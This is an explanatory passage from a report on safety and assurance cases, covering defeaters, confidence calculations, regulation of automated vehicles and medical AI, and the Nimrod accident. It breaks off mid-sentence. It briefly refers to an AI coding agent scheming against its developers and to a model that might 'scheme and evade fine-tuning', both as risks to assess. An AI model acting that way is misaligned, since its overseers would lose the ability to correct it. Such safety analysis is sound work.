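Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023), in *A PRISMA-driven systematic mapping study on system assurance weakeners*, found that researchers also wrote about "assurance deficits", "doubts" and "fallacies", sometimes interchangeably. They call all of these assurance weakeners. They searched five databases for work from 2012 to 2023 and kept 39 studies that deal with weakeners in the structure of the argument itself. Their classification has four kinds of uncertainty:

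- **Aleatory** uncertainty comes from variation in the world. Even if engineers know a detector's miss rate exactly, they can't predict whether it will miss the next pedestrian.
- **Epistemic** uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge, such as not knowing the miss rate for people who look unlike those in the test.
- **Ontological** uncertainty means that something relevant is missing from the model of the system altogether. A team that has never thought about skateboards has no estimate of how often the detector misses them.
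- **Argumentation** uncertainty comes from faulty reasoning, such as a circular argument.

More testing reduces epistemic uncertainty, and statistics can describe aleatory uncertainty. Ontological uncertainty is harder to deal with, because no calculation based on the contents of a case can reveal what is missing from it.

Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues also sort the published approaches by whether they represent, identify or mitigate weakeners. They suggest that the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel may be the best way to record weakeners. This standard format can express more than GSN or CAE and makes it easier to exchange cases between tools, but people still have to identify the weakeners before they can record them.

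Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, collected defeaters that people had actually raised and sorted them into seven categories. They searched twenty years of literature but often found partial cases with no defeaters. Their final set was six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on small drones. One category is logical fallacies, for which they reuse the taxonomy by Greenwell and colleagues. Another is contextual defeaters, such as wind that drains a drone's battery faster than expected. A third covers the validity of evidence, including problems with learned components. For example, a model that predicts wind may have had no training data on the gusts around tall buildings.

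This list is a useful checklist, but it is based on only six arguments. Gohar and colleagues warn that a taxonomy drawn from existing literature may overlook new kinds of risk.

### Recording and resolving defeaters

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing cases. Teams using it treat defeaters much as engineers treat hazards, searching for them systematically and recording each one in the case with its resolution. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on later papers about the method, describe three stages in which the team builds a positive case, looks for defeaters, and then decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

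While a defeater is unresolved, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. The team can resolve it in one of three ways:

1. They refute it, by showing that the objection is wrong.
2. They sustain it, and then have to change the system or the argument.
3. They accept it as a residual doubt, after assessing the risk. This is only appropriate for minor doubts.

This has the same effect as removing the radar assumption from the small case for the emergency brake. The rule is strict, but it prevents a lot of good evidence in one part of a case from hiding a serious gap in another.

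A finished assurance case must be indefeasible, which means the team has dealt with every doubt they know of and is confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision. The team doesn't have to be certain that the system is safe.

Nobody can check directly for doubts that nobody has thought of. In practice, judging a case to be indefeasible means judging how thoroughly people have searched for defeaters, and this depends on how well they understand the subject. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a case about an AI coding agent that schemes against its developers with one about a future superintelligence. The ways the coding agent could cause harm are easier to list, so a search for defeaters is more likely to cover them.

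Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest building a countercase, in which a second team argues that the system is unsafe. This is easier than arguing that it is safe, because one strong defeater is enough. But they warn that a team working entirely independently might raise objections irrelevant to the original argument.

### Weighing a piece of evidence

Evidence can be consistent with a claim and still barely support it. To judge how strongly evidence supports a claim, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false.

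Suppose an engineer is 50% sure that a detector meets its target. The team has a test that a detector passes with probability 0.95 if it meets the target and 0.30 if it does not. The detector passes. By Bayes' rule, the engineer's belief should now be

(0.95 × 0.50) / (0.95 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50) = 0.475 / 0.625 = 0.76

With an easier test, which even a bad detector passes with probability 0.90, the belief would rise only to 0.51.

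The final belief can therefore be a poor measure of the evidence. An engineer who was 90% sure at the start would still be about 90% sure after the easy test, and a reader who saw only that figure might credit the test for it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several measures that avoid this problem. One, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with its probability if *c* is false:

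(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim.

| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Belief, starting from 0.50 | Belief, starting from 0.90 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the harder test | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
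| Passes the easier test | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Fails the harder test | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.39 | −0.87 |

Failing the harder test would change the engineer's mind much more than passing it does.

A second test adds to the first only if its result was not already predictable. If the detector passes another test of the same difficulty with independent errors, the belief rises from 0.76 to 0.91. If the team reruns the first test on the same images, a second pass is practically certain and the belief stays at 0.76. Barrett and colleagues write that additional evidence is most valuable when it is "surprising" given the first evidence alone, but unsurprising if the claim is also true.

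Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers on these probabilities, and think that "low", "medium" and "high" are often enough. Their example is a test oracle, which engineers use to decide whether a program's output is correct. If a team's evidence for the oracle is that it worked well on the previous version of the system, but some requirements have changed since then, the old results don't show whether the oracle can check output against the new requirements. Someone who asks what the results would look like if the oracle were unsound will notice this without doing any arithmetic.

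Barrett and colleagues note that the method doesn't specify how much weight is enough for a given system, so each team has to choose its own threshold.

### From subclaims to the top claim

Suppose the evidence has given the team some confidence in each subclaim. If the step to the parent claim is deductive, the parent is true whenever all the subclaims are. With ten independent subclaims, each at 0.95, the probability that all are true is

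0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Without independence, one can still calculate a guaranteed minimum by adding up the doubts. Each subclaim has a 0.05 chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 10 × 0.05 = 0.50. The probability that all ten are true is therefore at least 0.50. (Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions behind this minimum, but it holds however the subclaims are related.)

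The ten figures alone only place the probability between 0.50, if no two subclaims are ever false together, and 0.95, if the subclaims are always either all true or all false. The 0.60 comes from assuming that they are independent.

Multiplying the confidence in each subclaim gives long arguments a low overall figure. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a product of 15 to 25 "high" confidences might count as "medium". If "high" means 0.95, the product is 0.46 for 15 subclaims and 0.28 for 25. An author who writes hidden assumptions down as side claims therefore gets a lower figure than one who leaves them out, even though writing them down makes the case better. According to Barrett and colleagues, Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the figures by hand to compensate, but this makes the result more subjective and harder to reproduce.

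The figure is the chance that every subclaim is true. The top claim may be true even if one subclaim is false, so a low figure also doesn't mean that the system is probably unsafe. For example, a detector that misses 8% of nearby pedestrians fails its target of at most 7%, but the brake might still be tolerably safe.

Supporting the same claim with two different arguments can raise confidence in it, although this helps less if both can be wrong for the same reason. Testing a brake in a simulator and on a track might provide two such arguments, but they would share any mistake in the list of hazards.

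### Conservative Bayesian reasoning

Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a detector fails in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters. This sounds very safe, but it leaves a 1% chance that the failure probability is higher, and they haven't said how much higher. Conservative Bayesian reasoning assumes the worst that is compatible with what people are prepared to state. Here the worst is a detector that always fails, so the expected failure probability is

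0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101

or about 1 in 100. Almost all of this comes from the 1% doubt. If the target were ten times stricter and the engineers were still 99% sure, the answer would hardly change. To bring the expected failure probability down to 1 in 10,000 in this way, they would have to be, for example, 99.995% sure that the detector fails in at most 1 of 20,000 encounters.

It can therefore be better to make a weaker claim with more confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a team that is 90% sure a system meets one safety level and, after some further work, becomes 99% sure that it does better than the level below. The team then needs to assume the worst only for the remaining 1%. For the detector, being 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, and assuming the worst otherwise, gives an expected failure probability of about 1 in 10. Also being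 99% sure that it is at most 1 in 1,000 reduces the expected probability to about 1 in 100.

Test results help too, because a detector that always fails would fail its first test. Suppose the engineers who were 99% sure of a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 now observe 1,000 independent, representative encounters without a failure. The worst case for the remaining 1% is now a detector that fails in about 1 in 1,000 encounters, because a much worse one would almost certainly have failed during the test and a much better one would add little to the risk. The expected failure probability falls to about 1 in 9,600.

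That is a strong conclusion to draw from 1,000 encounters, since the rule of three alone would give a bound of only 3 in 1,000. It depends mostly on the engineers' initial 99% confidence, so they need good reasons for that figure. The calculation also can't resolve doubts about whether the tests are representative.

For some conventional software, engineers can instead start from the probability that it has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby note that conservative Bayesian methods can use this probability to estimate how likely the software is to run for a long time without a critical failure. Developers of a pedestrian detector can't argue this way if they already know that it misses some people.

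### The dispute over numerical confidence

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) examined twelve proposed methods. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which connect claims and evidence through conditional probabilities. Five used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, which lets people leave part of their belief uncommitted. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway altered the proposers' own examples and showed that all twelve methods could give implausible results.

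An invented example, simpler than any of the twelve proposals, shows how a method can fail such a test. Suppose the method averages the confidence for ten hazards, each at 0.95. If new evidence shows that the system doesn't control one of them at all, the average falls only to about 0.86, and anyone who looked at it would think the system was nearly as safe as before.

Barrett and colleagues report that, in the same study, Graydon and Holloway also criticized the proposers for mostly illustrating their methods with examples and not testing them in controlled experiments or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods "require further validation before they should be recommended" as part of the basis for deploying a critical system.

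Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to avoid the first criticism, because they check the argument before calculating anything. In the ten-hazard example, the evidence about the uncontrolled hazard would be a sustained defeater, so the top claim would be unsupported whatever the average was. Their calculations are deliberately simple and conservative. They consider the absolute values of little significance, and would use the numbers to compare two versions of an argument or to find the subclaim where more work would help most.

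This is a good answer to the problem of the hidden hazard, but it still lacks validation, since nobody has shown that systems with higher scores turn out to be safer. Barrett and colleagues leave it to future work to confirm that Assurance 2.0 avoids the known problems. Even comparing scores can mislead if one argument scores lower only because its author wrote down more assumptions.

Many practitioners are sceptical as well. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews that Diemert, Shortt and Weber conducted with 19 people who work on assurance cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion, and one was positive. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates. The interviewees' opinions don't establish whether the methods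 work, but a number is unlikely to influence decision-makers who don't trust it.

### Trying it on a cyber-misuse case

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a published template, which argues that an AI model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. They concentrated on novel attacks, which a developer can't test for in advance. In their version, the developer claims to be able to detect a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days. This rests on three subclaims:

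- monitoring detects every novel attack within one day;
- the developer revises the safety case within another five days;
- the developer takes the model offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

Each of the three subclaims has a side claim about its evidence, and another side claim states that the three activities follow each other without delay, so seven claims need a probability. With invented probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, the product was 0.17. The doubts (one minus each probability) added up to 1.5, so the guaranteed minimum confidence was zero.

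They then calculated that a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven items to be 95% confident in the seven-day claim. The arithmetic would be the same for any argument with seven equally certain parts. The difficulty for AI lies in what the parts claim, because it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure that monitoring will notice a kind of attack nobody has seen before, or that executives will switch off a profitable product. The seven items are also only a small part of the whole case.

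Barrett and colleagues point out that the calculation also ignores dependence between the three activities, which may share a budget and a team. Finishing one early also leaves more time for the next. A developer who took two days to detect an attack but only four to revise the safety case would still meet the seven-day limit, even though the first subclaim would be false.

To obtain probabilities, they tried the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates, sees a summary of the group's answers and revises them. Their panel consisted of 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, each playing a role such as economist or policy analyst. They first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, though its probabilities were less extreme.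 But a forecaster who always stays close to the average can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events will happen.

They then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the template. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and evade fine-tuning. The estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points over ten repetitions, so the method is repeatable, but 50 copies of one model can easily share the same mistake. Some of the statements are too vague to have a meaningful probability. For example, "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" is true if there is any chance that they will.

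Barrett and colleagues had no method for deciding how much overall confidence would be acceptable, and they suspected that even 95% could be far too low for the most dangerous systems. They also had no good way to assess the residual doubt about monitoring. Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment before anyone accepts such a doubt, but the likelihood and severity of an attack are hard to estimate when its mechanism is unknown.

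They still found the exercise useful because it made them examine the case more closely. They also propose using the numbers to decide which defeater to investigate first. Each defeater's score adds how likely it is to hold to how much confidence would rise if the team refuted it, then divides by the work required. In their example, the doubt about detecting attacks scored 1.38 and the doubt about executives scored 0.85. Because the score adds likelihood and confidence gain, with equal weights a likely but trivial defeater can outrank an unlikely one that would matter much more. They advise teams to check how sensitive the ranking is to the weights.

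They suggest that future cases include the probability in the claim itself. "The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk" could become "the probability of cyber misuse causing more than a stated amount of harm is at most Z%". The author would then have to justify the number with facts about the system, rather than just score the finished argument.

### Why outsiders should look for defeaters

People who build a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they are prone to confirmation bias. Barrett and colleagues compare them to a defence lawyer, whose job is to argue one side as strongly as possible. A court can tolerate this because a prosecutor argues the other side. They want safety cases to have similar opponents, in three rounds:

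1. The team reviews its own case, for example by imagining that it has failed and asking why.
2. Experts from elsewhere in the organisation, who did not help to write the case, look for further defeaters.
3. Outsiders such as government agencies, evaluation organisations or independent researchers do the same.

The team revises the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review that found a risk of inadvertent launch in a missile defence system. One person involved attributed this partly to the reviewers' different mindset, since they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe. This is a single anecdote, and opposing biases won't always cancel out. Outsiders also need enough time and access to find problems, and the developer may control both.

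Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or merely restore it. A simple calculation suggests that the answer depends on how likely the reviewers were to find a flaw. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a case contains a serious flaw. If reviewers who would find such a flaw 70% of the time find nothing, the chance falls to about 7%. If they would find the flaw only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 18%. A safety case that reports "no unresolved defeaters" should therefore also describe who looked for them, for how long and with what access. One could test reviewers by planting known flaws in a copy of the case and counting how many they find.

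### Searching with language models

Looking for defeaters by hand is slow and depends on the analyst's imagination, so researchers have tried using language models. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on two cases for which human analysts had listed defeaters. One case, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters, was for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from its own particle beams. The other, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters, was for a small drone's battery. They gave the model one claim at a time, with no examples and no further information about the system, and two people compared its answers with the lists.

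The model fully identified more than half of the analysts' defeaters and partly identified more than a third. It missed 17, or about 14%. Many of these challenged an assumption behind the claim. For example, one claim concerned a safety mechanism that monitors a 10 MHz signal. An analyst asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since another signal of similar frequency might confuse the mechanism.

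When Gohar and colleagues asked for more defeaters of the battery claims, the model produced five reasonable ones that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might have to keep dodging something, such as birds, which sometimes attack drones. It also produced redundant and far-fetched suggestions, including budget constraints. The main results measure how many known defeaters the model found, but not how many useless suggestions an analyst would have to read to find them.

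GPT-3.5 is old, and current models would probably do better. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) covers the same task with a newer model and notes that existing methods often miss some types of weakener. Gohar and colleagues suggest giving models more knowledge of the system and having them examine several claims together. Examining claims together should help with problems like the brake's shared confidence threshold, which no one would notice by looking at a single claim.

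Matching a human list is also a limited test, because the list contains only what the analysts thought of. A harder test would be to give a model the early safety case of a system that later had an accident and check whether the model's list of doubts includes the one that turned out to matter. The accident would have to have happened after the model's training data was collected, or the model might repeat the investigation's findings.

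## Where assurance cases are required, and whether they make systems safer

People who recommend assurance cases for AI often argue that regulated industries already use them. As Feakins and colleagues point out, this argument works only if the methods of those industries carry over to AI. It also assumes that the industries rely on assurance cases, which is only partly true, and that the cases made those industries safer, which hardly anyone has tested.

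Assurance cases are best established in Britain. According to *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, new British systems in defence, nuclear power and rail need a safety case before they can be certified. Feakins and colleagues also include healthcare and high-rise buildings. Rules for systems with learned components vary much more. Some require an argument, while others require a list of documents or test results.

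### Standards for cars and trucks

An ordinary automatic emergency braking system mainly has to pass tests. UN Regulation No. 152 sets out how much a car must slow down for a dummy that crosses the road at 5 km/h. A test like this is easy to repeat and leaves little room for clever argument. But IIHS experiments showed that a car with a good rating can fail to slow down at all when the dummy's clothing changes.

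Automated vehicles face too many situations for a short list of tests to cover, so their standards depend more on argument. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but sets no minimum score or number of test miles. Much of the text is a checklist of prompts, such as hazards that other teams have overlooked, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The assessor may work for the developer's company if they are sufficiently independent of the team that built the vehicle.

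ISO 21448, the standard SMIRK's developers combined with AMLAS, describes a process in which the developer looks for conditions that could make a working system behave dangerously, tests the system in them, and justifies the decision to release it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI components and has a chapter on assurance arguments. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is more provisional than a full ISO standard. None of these documents gives an acceptable miss rate for a pedestrian detector, so a team like SMIRK's would still have to set and defend its own.

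### The United Nations rules on automated driving

The strongest legal demand for a safety case comes from the UN forum that writes common vehicle rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. They apply only to systems that do all of the driving, so they don't cover a braking system like SMIRK, which assists a driver.

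The rules are in two texts because they fall under two treaties. The draft UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, and each member decides how much of the regulation to put into national law.

Regulation No. 185 will not enter into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month. In a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still described the regulation as a draft. It will count as adopted, and enter into force, six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

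Both texts make the manufacturer show that its system is free from "unreasonable risk". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the required safety case as one with claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets out what else the draft global regulation demanded:

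- a safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, with internal and external audits;
- a description of the operating domain, including road types, weather, lighting and other traffic;
- evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with reasons to believe the simulator;
- monitoring in service, reports to the authorities, and use of what the manufacturer learns to update its list of hazards;
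- a recorder for safety-related data.

The regulation has no numerical pass mark. One requirement is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which no manufacturer could demonstrate by testing, as the rule of three shows. Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks these negotiations. This lets the rules cover very different vehicles, but without a numerical limit, two authorities could read the same case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is unreasonable. China's delegate described a more detailed national rule, based on the draft but with extra provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

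Officials are already finding problems with the text. Britain listed requirements that have no matching provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement, according to papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs. Japan is concerned about end-to-end driving, the single-model design that Salay and colleagues advised against, because investigators may not be able to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the cause of a crash. Several companies now favour the design, partly because it depends less on detailed maps. A vote on guidance for interpreting the rules is due in March 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

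The monitoring duty also requires safety performance indicators. The European Commission tested some on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of ordinary drivers. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883. For a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, this means the indicator rates the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. The result is promising, but the crashes involved human drivers, who make different mistakes from automated systems. Measuring following distance also would not detect a car's failure to recognise a pedestrian.

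### The American approach

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The government can set binding standards, but Sidley explains that federal law requires these to be objective and specific, which a safety case is not. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates road safety, asked for public comments on the UN draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the draft into its own regulations, though the draft may still influence what American regulators regard as a credible safety case.

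NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and may add a chapter on safety cases. The comment period runs until at least July 2027. According to Smart Cities Dive, a draft bill before Congress would require manufacturers to write a safety case and submit it to NHTSA, but they could certify it themselves. Congressman Bob Latta, who co-wrote the draft, introduced a bill on automated vehicles in February 2026. A subcommittee approved it 12 to 11, and Congress Docket (2026) lists no further action.

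Self-certification is an odd fit for safety cases. Anyone with a test track can show that a company's certified braking distance is wrong, but an outsider who wants to dispute a company's claim that its own safety argument is convincing first needs to see the argument and the evidence behind it.

### A driverless truck company's case

Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, published the framework of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles drive proficiently when nothing is wrong, they stay safe when something fails, the company keeps improving them, they withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. Including the last claim makes sense because nearly all the other evidence comes from the company.

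Aurora declared the case complete for its first route, between Dallas and Houston, and began driverless deliveries there in spring 2025. Aurora made that decision itself. A board of outside experts advises the company on safety, but no federal regulator had to approve the case. The public can inspect little beyond the structure of claims, so a reader can notice if Aurora has left out a hazard but can't check whether the test results support the claims.

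A few weeks after the launch, the truck manufacturer Paccar asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but maintained that its safety case showed this was unnecessary. Paccar's request doesn't establish that the safety case was wrong. But Paccar, as a business partner, could impose a precaution that the case didn't require, and it had access and bargaining power that members of the public lack.

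### Aviation

Airliners are among the safest machines people use, and developers certify their software by working through the objectives in DO-178C rather than by writing an assurance case. Rushby (2016) judged from the accident record that this approach "seems to work". European air traffic control does use safety cases, including the two in which Greenwell's reviewers found many fallacies. Aviation as a whole is therefore a poor example of an industry that relies on assurance cases.

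The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is taking a similar approach to learned components. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and lists objectives for each step from specifying the data to monitoring the model in service. Applicants have to provide evidence for each objective. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on turning this work into formal specifications. The required evidence is similar to that in AMLAS, but applicants can meet the objectives one at a time without writing a single argument connecting the results.

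### Medicine

In England, health software needs a clinical safety case, and often two. The NHS standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or surgery that deploys the software. Each requires a hazard log and a safety case report, and a clinician trained in risk management must approve them. The hospital or surgery needs its own case because a program that is safe in one clinic can be dangerous in another, for example if staff there have no time to check its output. NHS England's 2025 guidance applies both standards to AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes.

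The United States has one well-known medical precedent. Since 2010 its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body, to include a safety case when they apply to sell a new pump. For learned components, however, the FDA's most distinctive rule is about changes. A manufacturer that retrains a model might need new permission each time. Under a predetermined change control plan, the company asks for permission in advance. The plan has three parts:

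1. A description of the planned modifications, such as retraining an X-ray model on images from new scanners.
2. A protocol for making them, which says what data the company will use, how it will test the new version and what results the version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, taken together as well as one by one.

If the new version meets the criteria, the company can release it without another application. This is close to a safety case written before the evidence is collected, since the FDA judges in advance whether a given result would be good enough. It also prevents the company from setting the criteria after seeing the results. However, it doesn't cover unplanned changes, and a fixed set of tests may miss a new kind of mistake.

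### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" uses such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027. They apply from August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

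The EU AI Act doesn't require an assurance case. Its closest equivalent to a top claim is the requirement that the provider judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider doesn't have to argue explicitly from the evidence to that judgement, and for most of the listed uses it checks its own compliance. A company could still use an assurance case to organise its documents, and would probably find gaps in them sooner. Cars and aircraft are mostly exempt from these duties because they have their own approval laws, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it revises those laws.

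| Rule | What it mainly demands | Force |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 152 on emergency brakes | Test results | Binding in countries that apply it |
| UL 4600 | An argument, with a long list of prompts | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | A process, with an argument at the end | Voluntary |
| UN rules on automated driving | An argument, with audits and tests | One text is still a draft; countries must adopt the other |
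| EASA's machine-learning guidance | A checklist of objectives, with evidence | Not yet binding |
| NHS clinical safety standards | An argument and a hazard log | Binding in England |
| FDA change plans | Test results against criteria set in advance | Optional, but binding on a company that uses one |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | A checklist of duties and documents | From December 2027 |

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

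Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, had a safety case, completed in 2005. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in flight. It exploded before the crew could land, and all 14 people on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the government's inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel had probably escaped during refuelling, collected in a bay near the wing, and ignited on a very hot air pipe. The original designers had put the pipe close to the fuel system decades earlier, and later modifications, including the equipment for refuelling in flight, had made a fire more likely. Preparing the safety case was supposed to uncover hazards of this kind.

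According to its safety case, the Nimrod was acceptably safe to operate. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis between 2001 and 2004. Its engineers identified the bay as a place where fuel and a source of heat might meet. But they rated a fuel leak there as improbable, meaning that it might happen to one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet, although leaks on the Nimrod were fairly common. They also misunderstood when the pipe was hot.

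The rest of the work had similar problems. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but had given its customer the impression that the task was finished. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft then dealt with the remaining hazards on a badly flawed basis. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work even though its representative at the key meeting hadn't read the reports. Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

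In assurance-case terms, this was mostly a failure of evidence. Inferring "the risk of fire is tolerable" from "a leak is improbable" may have been reasonable, but the claim about leaks was false, and maintenance records could have shown that. Leaving 70% of the hazards open or unclassified was a separate fault, because an argument by hazard can't support its top claim until the author has dealt with every hazard.

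Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident. He wanted safety cases to be shorter and to involve the people who operate the aircraft. He also wanted them to be called "risk cases", so that nobody would begin by assuming the aircraft was safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea of risk cases and rejected it.

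### Whether arguing for safety biases the argument

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that setting out to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, because people then overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe. Habli and colleagues note that, in her view, safety cases may do harm even if they cost nothing.

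The Nimrod safety case illustrates her point, since the people who wrote it began with the belief that the aircraft was safe. But it doesn't show whether her alternative would have worked better, because the crucial mistake was in the hazard analysis, the activity she wants engineers to concentrate on. Engineers with the same assumption, budget and deadline might well have rated the leak as improbable in a hazard log too.

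One of the three main replies from defenders of safety cases is that independent reviewers should challenge them, as in the outside reviews that Barrett and colleagues propose. QinetiQ's role shows that appointing a reviewer is not enough if the reviewer doesn't read the reports. If a reviewer raises no objections to a case with hundreds of hazards, that should be a warning sign.

A second reply is to record counter-evidence in the case. In its 2007 safety standard, the Ministry of Defence told contractors to look for such evidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby's defeaters serve the same purpose. If the team that wrote the Nimrod safety case had been required to list evidence against "a leak is improbable", someone would have had to check the maintenance records. A biased author can still list only weak objections that are easy to refute, so this works much better alongside outside reviewers.

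The third reply is that Leveson's criticism assumes engineers write the case after they have built the system, when changing the design is expensive and everyone wants approval. Habli and colleagues reject the idea that safety cases are only produced at the end of development, but they accept confirmation bias as a credible risk. An author who starts early can still become attached to an argument, though a flaw found early costs less to fix and there is less reason to hide it.

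These replies and Leveson's objection are all plausible, but the replies have little experimental support. We can't tell from the Nimrod accident alone whether a better safety case or a different method would have been more likely to save the aircraft.

### Paper safety

Critics also say that safety cases produce "paper safety", documents that satisfy an auditor but leave the system as dangerous as before. Haddon-Cave thought that this had happened across the Ministry of Defence. He complained that the reports were long and obscure, were routinely outsourced to industry, and often ended up on a shelf. Feakins and colleagues use the term for safety cases that have become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what people already believe.

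Two remedies follow from this diagnosis. The first is to use the case when making decisions about the system, so that it leads to changes to the system. SMIRK's developers, for instance, added the cylinders to their training data after the detector had mistaken simple shapes for people. A case whose authors can't name a design decision that it affected has probably not made anything safer.

The other remedy is to keep the case up to date until the system goes out of use. The Nimrod's case was flawed before anyone could maintain it, but a good case can also become outdated, especially if the manufacturer keeps retraining a learned component. The UN rules legally require manufacturers to revise their list of hazards in the light of experience. Whether companies will do this properly is an empirical question. Habli and colleagues suggest that researchers could study many organisations to see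 whether accidents and incidents ever change the main structure of a case.

Both remedies cost money, which is part of the objection. An engineer who spends a month updating a document can't spend that month testing the brake. Defenders therefore have to show that an assurance case is worth more than the safety work it displaces, which is harder than showing that it has some value.

### What the empirical studies measured

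Two studies come up repeatedly in this debate. Neither compared the accident rates of systems with and without a safety case.

Mark Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed how six British industries use safety cases and why each adopted them, to judge whether healthcare providers should write them too. They found reasons for interest but also a common complaint that safety cases can encourage a tick-box attitude. This worried them because hospitals tend to have less developed safety management than industries such as nuclear power. They recommended that healthcare providers use safety cases to set out their risks openly, not to prove to regulators that a service is safe enough. They also called for research on effectiveness and cost. Their review can explain why industries adopted safety cases, but adoption isn't evidence that safety cases work, because it often follows a disaster or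 a change in the law.

For NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) first described twelve uses of assurance cases in different fields. In 2017 they published a second report, on what it would mean for assurance cases to "work". They reviewed the literature and interviewed people with experience of the method, then extracted seven claims that supporters make for it. According to Habli and colleagues, these are that assurance cases:

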